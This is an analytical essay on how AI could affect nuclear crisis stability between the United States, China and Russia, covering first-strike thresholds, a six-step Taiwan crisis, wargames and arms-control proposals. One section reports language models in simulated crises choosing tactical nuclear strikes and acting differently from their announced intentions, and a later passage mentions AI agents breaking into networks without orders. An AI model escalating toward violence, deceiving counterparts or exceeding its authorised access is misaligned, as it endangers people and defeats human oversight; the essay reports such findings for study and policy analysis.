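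The spiral returns if people act from nervousness instead of calculation, since each becomes more likely to shoot as the other looks more nervous. It also returns if governments are rational but depend on imperfect warning systems. Officers who fear an attack will accept weaker evidence that one has begun, to avoid missing it, which makes them more likely to respond to a false alarm. Their rival then has more to fear and accepts weaker evidence too.

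Schelling concluded from this that a country can gain by making its own surprise attack less likely to succeed, and might even pay to improve its enemy's warning system. He compared the two countries to distrustful business partners who each keep a padlock on a shared vault; if one partner cannot afford a padlock, the other should buy him one.

### When a leader would strike first

A simpler model shows where AI could matter. Suppose that peace costs a leader nothing, suffering a first strike costs S, and striking first costs F, because some of the enemy's weapons survive and retaliate. If the leader believes that the enemy will attack with probability p, waiting has an expected cost of p × S. Striking first costs F whatever the enemy intended. The leader therefore does better by striking if

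p > F ÷ S

When the enemy's force is secure, striking first hardly reduces the damage a country suffers. If it would suffer 100 units of damage when struck first and 95 when striking first, its leader should strike only when more than 95 per cent sure that an attack is coming. If AI exposed enough of the enemy's weapons to reduce the 95 to 60, the threshold would fall to 60 per cent.

American sensors that exposed Chinese launchers would lower the threshold for striking first in Washington, not in Beijing. Chinese leaders could not protect their country by striking first, because most deployed American warheads are on submarines that China probably cannot find. Striking first would be almost as bad for China as striking second, however vulnerable its own weapons were. The fear of losing its weapons is therefore a poor reason for China to launch an all-out attack. But Beijing would know that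 the sensors gave Washington more to gain from striking first, and would have more reason to take precautions.

Those precautions feed back into American fears. Suppose each side would put the chance of an attack at 10 per cent if its rival were calm, and adds half of the rival's own estimate, because a frightened rival disperses more weapons and accepts weaker evidence of an attack. Both estimates rise from 10 per cent to 15 and then 17.5, and level off at 20. If each side adds a share k of the other's estimate, they level off at

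0.1 ÷ (1 − k)

With k at 0.85, this is about 67 per cent, which is above the lower threshold but well below the higher one. The estimates would take 14 rounds to pass 60 per cent. Leaders would have many chances to interrupt the process in a crisis that lasted weeks, but fewer if software and shorter warning times made each round faster.

The threshold model leaves out the option of waiting for better information. Suppose a leader puts the chance of an attack at 70 per cent, and the chance that it will come in the next hour at only 7 per cent, and expects to know the enemy's intentions by the end of that hour. If the leader waits an hour and then strikes first only if the enemy does intend to attack, the expected loss is 0.07 × 100 + 0.63 × 60, or about 45. If the leader strikes now, it is 60. The leader should therefore wait, even though 70 per cent is above the threshold.

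The model leaves out small-scale nuclear use, such as firing one weapon at a warship to frighten the enemy into stopping. It also leaves out the horror of killing millions of people on the basis of a probability. If a leader counted that horror as a further loss of 45, F would rise from 60 to 105, and no level of fear would justify striking first.

### How conventional war could reach nuclear forces

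Inadvertent escalation occurs when a state does not expect its actions to look like a nuclear threat, but its enemy sees them as one and escalates. Talmadge (2017), in *Would China Go Nuclear?*, examined how a conventional war with the United States could lead China to do this. To win the war, American forces would probably attack Chinese missiles, submarines, air defences and command systems. These attacks could also weaken China's nuclear forces, and the pressures of war could make Beijing especially pessimistic about the damage. Talmadge thinks China might then see limited nuclear use as its least bad option, either to gain a military advantage or to force the United States to stop.

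Talmadge used submarines as an example in a 2018 essay, which the magazine Majalla reprinted as *Beijing's Nuclear Option*. China could blockade Taiwan with submarines that carry only conventional weapons, and the US Navy would want to sink them. It might hit a nuclear-armed submarine by mistake, or destroy shore facilities that serve both kinds. Talmadge argued that if the United States fought as it had for the previous 30 years, it would almost certainly damage some Chinese nuclear capabilities.

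Her analysis predates China's 320 desert silos. Conventional attacks on coastal bases would not hit the silos, so if China has loaded many of them, a war over Taiwan would endanger a smaller share of its missiles than when she wrote. The silos would still depend on warning sensors and communications, which most concern James Acton, a physicist at the Carnegie Endowment.

Acton (2018) notes that some Chinese missile bases are responsible for both nuclear and conventional brigades, which suggests that the two share some communications. He believes China, Russia and the United States all plan to attack such shared systems with conventional weapons. Such an attack could make the victim fear a nuclear first strike and feel pressure to act while it still could. Even a victim confident that its weapons would survive might misread the attack as preparation for nuclear use, or worry that losing its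 sensors would soon leave it unable to limit the damage from a nuclear attack, and act before that happened.

Talmadge and Acton base their arguments on weapons, deployments and military plans, and no war between major nuclear powers has tested those arguments. The Atlantic Council, a Washington research organisation, is less worried about escalation. It argues that weapons with both nuclear and conventional roles make a disarming attack harder to plan, and may deter leaders from attacking them at all. It also says that the United States can plan to hit its adversaries' dual-purpose weapons "without undue fear of inadvertent nuclear escalation". These claims are hard to reconcile, because American planners ought to fear a risk of escalation that is large enough to deter an attack.

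### A Taiwan crisis in six steps

Suppose China blockades Taiwan and American aircraft carriers move towards the island. Chinese officers see more American drones and patrol aircraft off their coast, and American satellites that have changed course to pass over Chinese missile bases. The US Navy may only want to find the conventional missiles that could sink its carriers. But the Chinese officers could conclude that the United States is listing targets for a first strike, and they cannot see what American software does with the images. American officers might not notice the alarm, because they consider the flights an ordinary precaution. They could reduce the alarm by keeping aircraft away from bases that house only intercontinental missiles.

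Beijing then sends mobile launchers out of their garrisons and moves warheads out of storage. American satellites record convoys, open tunnels and a burst of radio traffic. China may be protecting weapons that it fears losing, or it may be getting ready to fire them. The two are especially hard to distinguish because China stores its warheads separately from its missiles, so crews have to mount them in either case. China could send the launchers out in stages and tell Washington in advance, but it would give up some secrecy.

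American software flags the dispersal as preparation for a launch. War on the Rocks' *AI, Autonomy, and the Risk of Nuclear War* describes how such programs could alert commanders to launcher movements, which might give them more time to think but might also help them attack first. Suppose that before the dispersal, American analysts put the chance of a Chinese nuclear attack at 10 per cent, and that China would disperse its launchers before 90 per cent of such attacks. If the program learned from peacetime data, in which it saw dispersals only 5 per cent of the time, it would raise the estimate to about 67 per cent. But governments also disperse their launchers when they fear being attacked. If China would do so half the time in a crisis just to protect them, the correct estimate is about 17 per cent.

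An officer could catch this mistake by checking the program's assumptions about innocent dispersals. That would be difficult if the program gave a recommendation without its reasons. Chernavskikh and Palayer of SIPRI warn that such opaque advice can bias commanders towards acting. If nobody catches the mistake, American bombers go on alert, and Beijing sees them without knowing that a faulty estimate was the cause.

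In a war, American missiles might hit Chinese radars and communications centres to open a path for American aircraft and stop attacks on American ships. Chinese leaders could then lose a warning radar and contact with some nuclear brigades, which is what they would expect to see just before a nuclear attack. A real first strike would also aim at the silos and launchers at almost the same moment, so Chinese officers could check whether any of those had been hit. The United States could leave systems that serve both conventional and nuclear forces off its target list, but it would lose more ships and aircraft.

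Chinese engineers next find an intruder in a military network. American hackers may have entered it years ago to read messages or to protect US aircraft carriers, or they may be about to block an order for nuclear retaliation. The discovery is weaker evidence of a new attack than it seems, because engineers search much harder during a war and so find old intrusions as well as new ones. Records of when the intruder entered could help them tell the difference. Beijing could switch to back-up channels, which would be much safer than giving local commanders permission to launch. Washington may not know that China has found anything, and may not understand why Chinese units suddenly change how they communicate.

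Finally, a Chinese satellite appears to detect missiles rising from the Pacific. They could be conventional missiles aimed at an air base, a sensor error or the start of a nuclear attack. American missiles have already destroyed the radar that might have settled the question. American commanders know what they have fired but may not realise how it looks from Beijing. Chinese leaders could have about five minutes to decide. They can wait for an explosion if they believe that some of their weapons will survive, but if they believe that none will, waiting could mean losing their only chance to retaliate. Launching would not protect China from missiles already on their way, and if the warning was false, it would start a nuclear war.

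The crisis could stop escalating at any of six steps. If the chance of continuing were 50 per cent at each step, the crisis would continue through all six only about 1.6 per cent of the time. But a government that has misread one event is more likely to misread the next. If the chances of continuing were instead 50, 60, 70, 80, 90 and 90 per cent, the crisis would continue through all six about 14 per cent of the time. Nobody knows the real numbers, and even leaders who misread every event might refuse to launch.

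### The Russian variant

In a war between Russia and NATO in the Baltic region, the United States might lose its sensors. Acton said in Ploughshares' *Why the Next Shooting War Could Go Nuclear* that Russia might attack American early-warning satellites to help its conventional missiles get past defences in Europe. Washington could mistake the attack for preparation for nuclear war. American officers could still look for incoming missiles with ground radars, and the president could wait for their report.

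Moscow might misread NATO's actions in turn. A large wave of cruise missiles aimed at Russian air defences could meet the condition in Russia's 2024 doctrine about a massive launch of air and space weapons, even if none was heading for a nuclear base. NATO could reduce this risk by using fewer missiles at once and keeping them away from Russia's nuclear forces, but more of them might then fail to reach their targets.

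The last steps could go faster than in the Taiwan crisis, because Russia's silo and submarine missiles already carry their warheads. But Russia's force is much more secure than China's, so an American first strike would do less to limit the damage, and Washington's threshold would stay close to 95 per cent. Russian leaders would also have less reason to think that losing a few radars or launchers meant losing their ability to retaliate.

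### Wargames with human players

In *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023) tested how people react when hackers can reach nuclear command systems. They ran a wargame with 580 players in 115 teams, at places including the US Naval War College, Harvard, Norway and Argentina. Each team of four to six people acted as the cabinet of an imaginary nuclear-armed country. In the first scenario, an equally powerful neighbour claimed a border region and stirred up an uprising there. In the second, the neighbour invaded, moved its nuclear forces and considered using them first.

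The researchers randomly assigned each team to one of four groups. Teams in the first group had an exploit, a way to break into the neighbour's nuclear command system and prevent a launch. Teams in the second learned that the neighbour had such an exploit against them. Both conditions applied to the third group, and neither applied to the fourth.

| What the team had | Nuclear alert, first scenario | Used the exploit, second scenario | Used nuclear weapons, second scenario |
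|---|---|---|---|
| An exploit only | 41% | 82% | 21% |
| An exploit and a vulnerability | 38% | 92% | 11% |
| A vulnerability only | 28% | not applicable | none |
| Neither | 28% | not applicable | none |

No team used nuclear weapons in the first scenario, and 9 per cent did in the second. If the four groups were about the same size, that was roughly nine teams, all with an exploit. If the exploit made no difference, the chance that all nine would have had one is less than one in 500. The gap between 21 and 11 per cent is much less certain, because it reflects nuclear use by about six teams in one group and three in the other.

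This result matches the threshold model better than the idea that frightened countries attack first. Teams that thought they could disarm the neighbour took the most risks. In the second scenario, 39 of the 43 teams that described an attack on the neighbour's nuclear forces planned to include a cyberattack on its command system. Vulnerable teams were more careful. In the group with only a vulnerability, 60 per cent of players in the first scenario and 48 per cent in the second said the vulnerability made them more restrained about nuclear weapons. Some doubted that their weapons would work at all.

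Several of the vulnerable teams, however, created a different danger by giving launch authority to lower-ranking commanders or making launches automatic. One team with both an exploit and a vulnerability told its commanders to retaliate with nuclear weapons after either a nuclear attack or a successful attack on the command system. Under such an order, the intrusion in the Taiwan crisis could start a nuclear war without another decision by the country's leaders.

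Schneider and her colleagues deliberately made the exploit unrealistically powerful, so the game shows what people might do if they believed in such a weapon. In the second scenario, just over 30 per cent of the teams without an exploit wrote one into their plans anyway. Nobody played the neighbour, so no team had to face a response, and the two countries were equally strong, unlike the United States and China. About 71 per cent of the players were American, and only 16 per cent claimed nuclear expertise.

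Schneider (2026), in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability*, criticised much of the writing on this subject for relying on unfounded guesses about what hackers can do and how leaders would respond. She argues that the danger depends on how a country builds its networks. If a system relies on a few central points, an enemy has a reason to attack them. Accidents and misreadings are also more likely when nuclear and conventional forces share complicated networks. In her view, the greatest risk of escalation comes from cyberattacks that exploit trust in data to make decisions worse.

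A separate set of games suggests that a rival's AI may be less frightening in itself than these arguments imply. *Algorithmic Stability* describes crisis simulations that the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research organisation, ran in early 2023 with players who had at least ten years of national security experience. The organisers varied what players knew about how far a rival power had adopted AI, and saw no effect on their strategies. But learning that a rival uses a lot of AI is much less alarming than learning that it has found your launchers.

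### Wargames with language models

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play 21 games as leaders of rival nuclear powers. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then privately chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. To represent accidents, the game sometimes replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one, and only that model was told about the replacement.

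Claude used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield, in 86 per cent of its games, Gemini in 79 per cent and GPT-5.2 in 64 per cent. All-out nuclear war was rare. Gemini chose it once, on the fourth turn of a scenario about fear of a first strike, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice because of the game's random accidents. No model chose any of the eight options for conceding or surrendering, even when losing.

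GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Payne cautions that the games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the scenarios. If the deadlines did contribute, software that advises leaders could become more aggressive when an ultimatum is about to expire.

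These games are weak evidence of how human leaders would behave. A model cannot be killed in a war it starts, and it has no family, voters or cabinet to restrain it. Every game also ended with a winner and a loser, so a model gained little by accepting a compromise that a real leader might welcome. Payne argues that such simulations are useful only if researchers check them against known patterns of human reasoning. He cites a 2024 comparison by Lamparth and colleagues in which language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China.

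The results may not apply to other models or languages either. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) notes that all of Payne's games were in English, and raises the possibility that another language's cultural associations could make a model more restrained. But the tendency to escalate is not unique to his games. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes an earlier simulation in which models ran eight countries through a 14-day crisis, and none de-escalated over its course. The results matter most if officers ask such models for advice during a crisis, because the models could make escalation look like the normal choice.

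### The case that leaders are cautious

Sceptics point out that no country has ever launched nuclear weapons because it feared losing them, and that leaders have usually become more careful as a crisis grew worse. On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, a Soviet missile shot down an American spy plane over Cuba and killed its pilot. President John F. Kennedy had earlier agreed to retaliate if this happened, but he held back, and the next day Nikita Khrushchev announced that the Soviet missiles would leave. Kennedy did not want to risk a first strike, even though the Soviet Union then had at most a few dozen intercontinental missiles and a strike might have considerably limited the damage it could do to the United States.

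A closer comparison is the 1969 crisis between China and the Soviet Union. After border clashes that year, Soviet officials hinted that they might attack China's small nuclear force. Chinese leaders took the threat seriously enough to leave Beijing and put their forces on alert that October. They also opened talks with Moscow, and China fired no nuclear weapons. In May 2025, India struck an air base close to the headquarters that oversees Pakistan's nuclear weapons, and the two countries agreed to a ceasefire the same day.

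Chinese strategic writing gives another reason to expect caution. For *Dangerous Confidence?*, Cunningham and Fravel (2019) studied Chinese-language sources and interviewed Chinese experts. They found that these experts doubt anyone could control a nuclear war once it began, and concluded that Chinese leaders would avoid even limited use. This is the most direct challenge to Talmadge, who thinks Beijing might choose limited use as the least bad option. But her argument concerns a government that already believes it is losing its deterrent, and peacetime interviews are a weak guide to what such a government would do.

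Cunningham and Fravel still see a risk of nuclear escalation. The same Chinese experts are confident that a conventional war would stay conventional, while American decision-makers are more confident that they could control a limited nuclear war. In a conventional war, China might therefore take risks that the United States would answer with nuclear threats, and neither side would expect the other's reaction.

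The historical record is also short. If leaders had come through ten serious nuclear crises without using nuclear weapons, the chance of nuclear use in each could plausibly have been as high as one in four. And cautious leaders cannot always control the people below them. On the day Kennedy decided not to retaliate, American ships dropped practice depth charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface, without knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. By some accounts, the captain wanted to fire it and another officer talked him out of it.

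Kennedy and his advisers also had nearly a week to debate in secret before he told the public about the missiles in Cuba, and several of them changed their minds in that time. Chinese leaders who received a satellite warning of missiles launched from the Pacific might have five minutes to decide how to respond.

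## Measures that could reduce the fear

Leaders with five minutes to decide whether missiles are coming can do little to correct a mistaken fear, so governments have to deal with it beforehand. The four ways to defeat a second strike are finding and destroying the weapons, intercepting missiles, blocking the order to fire, and combining these methods. When judging a proposal, it helps to ask which of these it would restrict, whether the other side can check compliance, and what the country making the promise gives up.

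The answers to the last two questions determine how far a promise can reassure. Suppose a Chinese planner sees a 20 per cent chance that Washington wants to be able to disarm China. If Washington would make a promise whether or not it had that aim, the promise leaves the estimate at 20 per cent. But suppose Washington would accept a checkable limit on its interceptors nine times in ten if it had no such aim, and only one time in ten if it did. Accepting the limit would then lower the estimate to

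(0.2 × 0.1) ÷ (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.9) = 0.02 ÷ 0.74

or about 3 per cent. Promises that cost nothing are therefore the easiest to agree on and the least reassuring. Even a costly one may not last, since a later president can withdraw from it, as Bush withdrew from the ABM Treaty.

### Promises of human control

On 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Paul Scharre and Michael Depp, who had argued for such a commitment, told War on the Rocks (2026) that it was a valuable first step but left much to do. The commitment changed little for Washington, because US policy already required a human in the loop. Scharre and Depp also said that putting AI into nuclear operations was "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon.

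The statement addresses the danger that a machine might start a nuclear war by mistake, but it restricts none of the four ways to defeat a second strike. American software could find Chinese launchers, tell warheads from decoys and help hackers enter a command network while a human still made every decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither side can check whether the other is keeping its promise.

Even the narrower promise of human control is unclear. Su, Wan and colleagues (2025) found in the SIPRI report *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* that governments have not defined which actions a human must control. They note that in China, "nuclear command, control and communications" refers mainly to the software in technical control systems, while the American definition also covers situational awareness and planning. If the two governments promised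 human control over these systems, they might mean different things.

A human who makes the final decision can still depend on a machine. Kimball (2026), who heads the Arms Control Association, warns in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* that commanders under pressure may have to choose from options that an algorithm has drawn up. He calls the human-in-the-loop principle necessary but insufficient.

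The UN General Assembly went further on 1 December 2025, when it adopted a resolution proposed by Mexico, according to Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*. The resolution, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), demands human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems and of the decision to launch. It also urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies ruling out systems that start decisions on nuclear use by themselves. It is not legally binding, and like the 2024 statement, it covers AI in a country's own command system rather than AI the country might use against a rival's forces.

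The UN resolution on AI in nuclear command systems received 118 votes in favour, nine against and 44 abstentions. No nuclear-armed state supported it. The United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea voted against, and China, India and Pakistan abstained. *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus*, published by RSIS, a research school in Singapore, summarises their reasons. The United States, Britain and France objected that the text did not reflect AI's possible benefits for command systems. Russia thought the nuclear states should discuss the matter among themselves first. Pakistan complained that the resolution overlooked risks outside command systems, which are closer to what Chinese and Russian analysts fear.

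RSIS suggests that the nuclear states opposed the resolution because even a non-binding text can create expectations about how they should behave. Their votes don't show that any government wants machines to launch nuclear weapons, and the resolution notes that Britain and France had already promised to maintain human control.

In early December 2026, ETV Bharat reported that 75 states had called for nuclear weapons to remain entirely under human control. They made the call at the first review conference of the treaty that bans nuclear weapons, which none of the nine nuclear-armed states attended.

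### The US–China dialogue and the Shenzhen summit

In September 2026, after Xi visited Washington, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* describes the dialogue as a way for the two countries to notify each other of AI-related threats.

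A communication channel between Washington and Beijing could help if a commercial AI model broke into a Chinese military network without orders, as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Washington could warn Beijing before Chinese engineers found the intrusion, and an early warning with technical details would be more believable than an explanation after the discovery.

On 19 November 2026, Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen and declared that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. They also promised to "conduct a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks". According to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026), they gave no timetable and did not mention treaty negotiations. Putin acknowledged that the declaration set no ambitious goals and was not binding. The three countries had already used the same words about nuclear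 war in the White House's *P5 Statement on Preventing Nuclear War and Avoiding Arms Races* (2022).

Published accounts of the three-way meeting do not mention any discussion of AI in nuclear weapons. Trump and Xi discussed AI in a separate meeting. The next day the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Trump said only that they had agreed guardrails were good. More than a week later, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

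If Bessent's account is accurate, the understanding covers more than the 2024 statement, because it would also apply to a conventional attack on Chinese launchers. But it requires less of the human, since an officer who approved 1,000 targets without checking any would still be "involved". It also does not restrict the search for those targets, and Bessent said it would not affect the two countries' competition for supremacy in AI.

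### What stronger measures would restrict

The table applies the three questions to seven proposals from the American side. China and Russia would usually have to make the same promise.

| Measure | What it would restrict | Can the rival check? | What Washington would give up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acknowledging mutual vulnerability | Nothing directly | No | Perhaps some of its allies' confidence |
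| No intrusions into nuclear command systems | Blocking of orders | Only by catching an intruder | Intelligence, and a possible way to stop a launch |
| Waters where nobody hunts submarines | Search for submarines | Partly | Tracking of submarines as they leave port |
| A cap on interceptors in orbit | Interception | Mostly | Defence against several North Korean missiles at once |
| Notice of missile launches | Nothing, but prevents some false alarms | Yes | A little secrecy about tests |
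| Hotline for incidents | Nothing, but can correct misreadings | Yes, when someone uses it | Almost nothing |
| Exchanges on AI in warning systems | Nothing, but may prevent errors | Poorly | Some secrecy about its own weaknesses |

None of the seven measures would restrict the search for mobile launchers, where AI is most likely to make a difference. Inspectors could not confirm that the United States had deleted its software for recognizing launchers, because engineers could keep a copy anywhere. A limit on radar satellites would be easier to check, but American forces would want those satellites for a conventional war. China and Russia would therefore have to depend mainly on their own decoys, tunnels and changes of routine.

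### Mutual vulnerability and the allies

The United States could acknowledge mutual vulnerability with China without giving up any weapons, and a later president could withdraw the acknowledgement in a day. It would therefore provide little evidence about American capabilities. Its value would be political, because Chinese officials who want a more stable relationship before starting nuclear talks might see it as a reason to begin.

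Kimball proposes a related promise that the sole purpose of nuclear weapons is to deter nuclear attack. China suggested something similar in 2024, when it invited the other four nuclear-weapon states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises to promise one another not to use nuclear weapons first. Neither promise can be checked, because the same missiles can be used for a first strike or for retaliation.

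American allies are the main obstacle to both. Japan, South Korea and other NATO members rely on the United States to use nuclear weapons in their defence if necessary, an arrangement known as extended deterrence. They may find this commitment more believable if the United States could limit the damage it would suffer in a nuclear war. If the United States acknowledged that it was vulnerable, Japanese officials could conclude that it would not risk Los Angeles to defend Tokyo, and South Korea might decide to build its own bomb. France built its nuclear force partly because President Charles de Gaulle doubted that the United States would sacrifice New York for Paris.

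Supporters of an acknowledgement can reply that West Germany and Japan remained under American protection for decades while Soviet missiles could destroy American cities. Damage limitation may also protect the allies less than they suppose. In the earlier 90 per cent case, about 17 Chinese warheads still reached the United States after an American first strike. Being able to launch such a strike would not make a president more willing to fight for Tokyo if he or she would not risk 17 cities to defend it.

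This reply answers the military point well, but the allies' confidence also depends on how they learn of the decision. If Washington told Beijing first, Tokyo might conclude that the Americans were bargaining without consulting Japan. CNAS's *Averting AI Armageddon* (2025) advises Washington to consult allies closely about how AI will affect extended deterrence, and Washington could do so before making China any offer.

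### A ban on intrusions

A ban on intrusions into nuclear command systems would deal with the one weakness that silos, launchers and submarines share. It would also deprive each side of useful intelligence. American hackers reading a missile brigade's messages might learn that warheads were leaving storage, or that an alarming satellite picture showed only an exercise.

No inspector could prove that a network contained no intruders, but its owner might catch one. Suppose the owner has a 20 per cent chance of finding any given intrusion within a year. A single intrusion would then escape notice four times in five, while the chance of finding at least one of five separate intrusions would be

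1 − 0.8⁵

or about 67 per cent. A ban would therefore discourage widespread hacking more than one carefully hidden intrusion, which might be the more dangerous of the two. The owner would also have to establish which country had sent the intruder and when it had entered.

The two sides would have to say which networks the ban covered, and a list of nuclear networks would help anyone who planned to break the ban. If conventional DF-26 units shared one of those networks, the ban would stop the United States from attacking it even while the missiles threatened US aircraft carriers. China could avoid this by moving nuclear messages to separate networks, which would make its command system safer with or without a ban. China might also doubt that a ban would hold in a war, since in Schneider and her colleagues' wargame, most teams that had an exploit used it after their neighbour invaded.

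A more modest measure would be a duty to report interference. In a 1971 agreement, the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other immediately of signs of interference with their missile-warning systems if it could create a risk of nuclear war. China has no such agreement with the United States. With one, Chinese engineers who found an intruder during a crisis would have an agreed way to raise it before their leaders assumed the worst, but doing so would also reveal the discovery to the Americans.

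### Waters closed to submarine hunters

During the Cold War, arms control specialists proposed that each side name waters where the other would not hunt its missile submarines, but the superpowers never agreed on any such zones. The country whose submarines hid in a zone would be best placed to detect violations, because it could line its own coast with seabed sensors. It would easily detect ships and patrol aircraft, but quiet attack submarines would be harder to find. An attack submarine could still stay just outside the zone and follow a missile submarine that left it.

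If the United States agreed to stay out of much of the South China Sea, it would seem to accept Chinese claims there that the Philippines and Vietnam dispute. Agreeing to stay out of the Bohai Gulf, which Chinese territory almost surrounds, would be much easier. But it would also reassure Beijing less, because American attack submarines would have trouble operating in such shallow, well-defended water anyway.

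A small zone would also make submarines easier to find if the promise failed. The Bohai Gulf covers about 78,000 square kilometres. By the earlier search formula, 1,000 underwater vehicles, each with a sweep width of one kilometre, would have about a 72 per cent chance of finding a given submarine there in ten hours, if they could sustain 10 km/h and survive Chinese defences. In an area of a million square kilometres, their chance would be below 10 per cent. China should therefore use such a zone in addition to its other hiding places.

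### A cap on interceptors in orbit

A limit on space-based interceptors would do more than the other measures to protect Russia's and China's ability to retaliate. It would be easier to agree on now, before the Space Force begins its planned purchases in 2030. China and Russia have objected specifically to the plan to put interceptors in orbit, according to Daily Pakistan.

The table shows what a cap might achieve. It starts from the 27 warheads that China launched in the earlier 90 per cent case, each on its own missile, and keeps the earlier assumptions about interceptors in orbit and on the ground.

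| Interceptors in orbit | Missiles destroyed from orbit | Warheads arriving |
|---|---|---|
| none | none | about 17 |
| 2,000 | about 2 | about 15 |
| 7,800 | about 8 | about 9 |
| 100,000 | nearly all | fewer than 1 |

A cap of 2,000 orbital interceptors would leave China's ability to retaliate almost intact. The United States would still have some defence against a single North Korean missile, since reliably destroying one takes more than 1,600 interceptors by the forum post's estimate. It would give up the ability to stop several at once from orbit.

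China and Russia could check an agreement limiting interceptors in orbit by counting satellites with telescopes and radar, though they might not be able to tell an interceptor from a communications satellite. The agreement would therefore need advance notice of launches and perhaps inspections on the ground. A country could also build interceptors and keep them in storage, but putting thousands of them into orbit would take many rocket launches, which the other side would see.

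The usual American objection is that Moscow would use such talks to constrain missile defence in general. It probably would try, since it has complained about American defences for more than 20 years. But Washington could refuse to discuss the interceptors in Alaska and California and ask for something in return. In May 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the ABM Treaty on the same day as an agreement that froze their numbers of missile launchers. In a comparable bargain today, Washington might ask Russia to restore inspections and data exchanges or give up Poseidon. If Moscow offered nothing, Washington could leave the talks before it had limited anything.

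### Notices, hotlines and talks about warning

The remaining measures would help leaders avoid acting on a mistake. Under a 1988 agreement, Washington and Moscow must give each other at least 24 hours' notice before testing intercontinental or submarine-launched missiles. China and Russia made their own notification agreement in 2009. China warned the United States before firing an intercontinental missile into the Pacific in September 2024, but the two countries have no standing agreement requiring such notice.

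Advance notice of a launch works only if it reaches the radar operators, and Norway's notice in 1995 did not. Such notice would also be of little use in the last step of the Taiwan crisis, because no commander would warn the enemy of a conventional missile attack.

A hotline could help there if both sides answered calls. *The Latest* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that Xi, in Shenzhen, called for crisis communication mechanisms to minimise misjudgements. But China might not answer. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Some Chinese analysts think that a reliable hotline would encourage American forces to take more risks near China, much as a seat belt might encourage a driver to speed.

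Exchanges about AI in warning systems would be a newer measure. Kimball suggests that military officials report regularly on the AI tools they use in nuclear operations, and that independent auditors check their safeguards. He also proposes technical talks on "firebreaks", automatic blocks that would stop AI-enabled actions from leading to nuclear escalation. Su and colleagues suggest that nuclear-armed states identify which features of AI systems they find destabilising, and start with goals that are easy to reach.

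Officers could, for example, explain how many separate sensors must detect an attack before an alert reaches their leaders, or how their software handles records of past false alarms. They would have to leave out details that might help an enemy deceive the system. Russian and American officers have worked together before. Around New Year 2000, when many people feared that computers would fail at the date change, they watched missile-warning data side by side in Colorado. The two governments agreed in 2000 to build a permanent centre in Moscow, but it never opened.

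Beijing has usually resisted openness about its nuclear forces. A small force gains some protection from American uncertainty about how many missiles it has and where they are. Kang reports in *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit* that China still wants Washington and Moscow to make large cuts before it accepts limits. China suspended nuclear talks with the United States in July 2024 to protest arms sales to Taiwan.

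Launch notices, a hotline and talks about false alarms would not reveal where any launcher was hiding or which silos held missiles. China's launch notification agreement with Russia shows that it can accept such measures with a country it trusts more. As China's arsenal grows, the arsenal's survival should also depend less on secrecy, though Beijing may still hold back openness in the hope of winning concessions over Taiwan. Arms Control Association's *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China* reports that early in 2026 American officials sent Russia and China detailed proposals on possible first steps.

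### Signs that a measure is working

Governments can hold summits and sign declarations whether or not their fears have changed. Better evidence that a measure is working is behaviour that would be unlikely if it were failing. For a hotline, this would be an officer with authority answering within minutes after a collision at sea, since a routine test proves little. For launch notices, it would be China continuing to send them after an American arms sale to Taiwan. A promise of human control would mean more if each government published a list of the functions it covered and said whether they included warning of an attack.

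It is harder to tell whether the fear has declined. China might keep most of its warheads in storage, hold fewer drills for firing many silo missiles at once and stop moving towards launch on warning because its leaders had become more confident that their weapons would survive. But a plutonium shortage or an unfinished warning system could produce some of the same changes. Greater confidence would be a more convincing explanation if the changes came soon after a limit on American interceptors and appeared in several parts of the force. A measure could still be working if a country improved its camouflage, because a country that is confident its weapons are well hidden has less reason to fire them early.

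A crisis would provide the best evidence of whether China and the United States believe each other's assurances. If China sent out its launchers and told Washington why, and the United States kept its bombers off alert, each would be taking a real risk by trusting the other.
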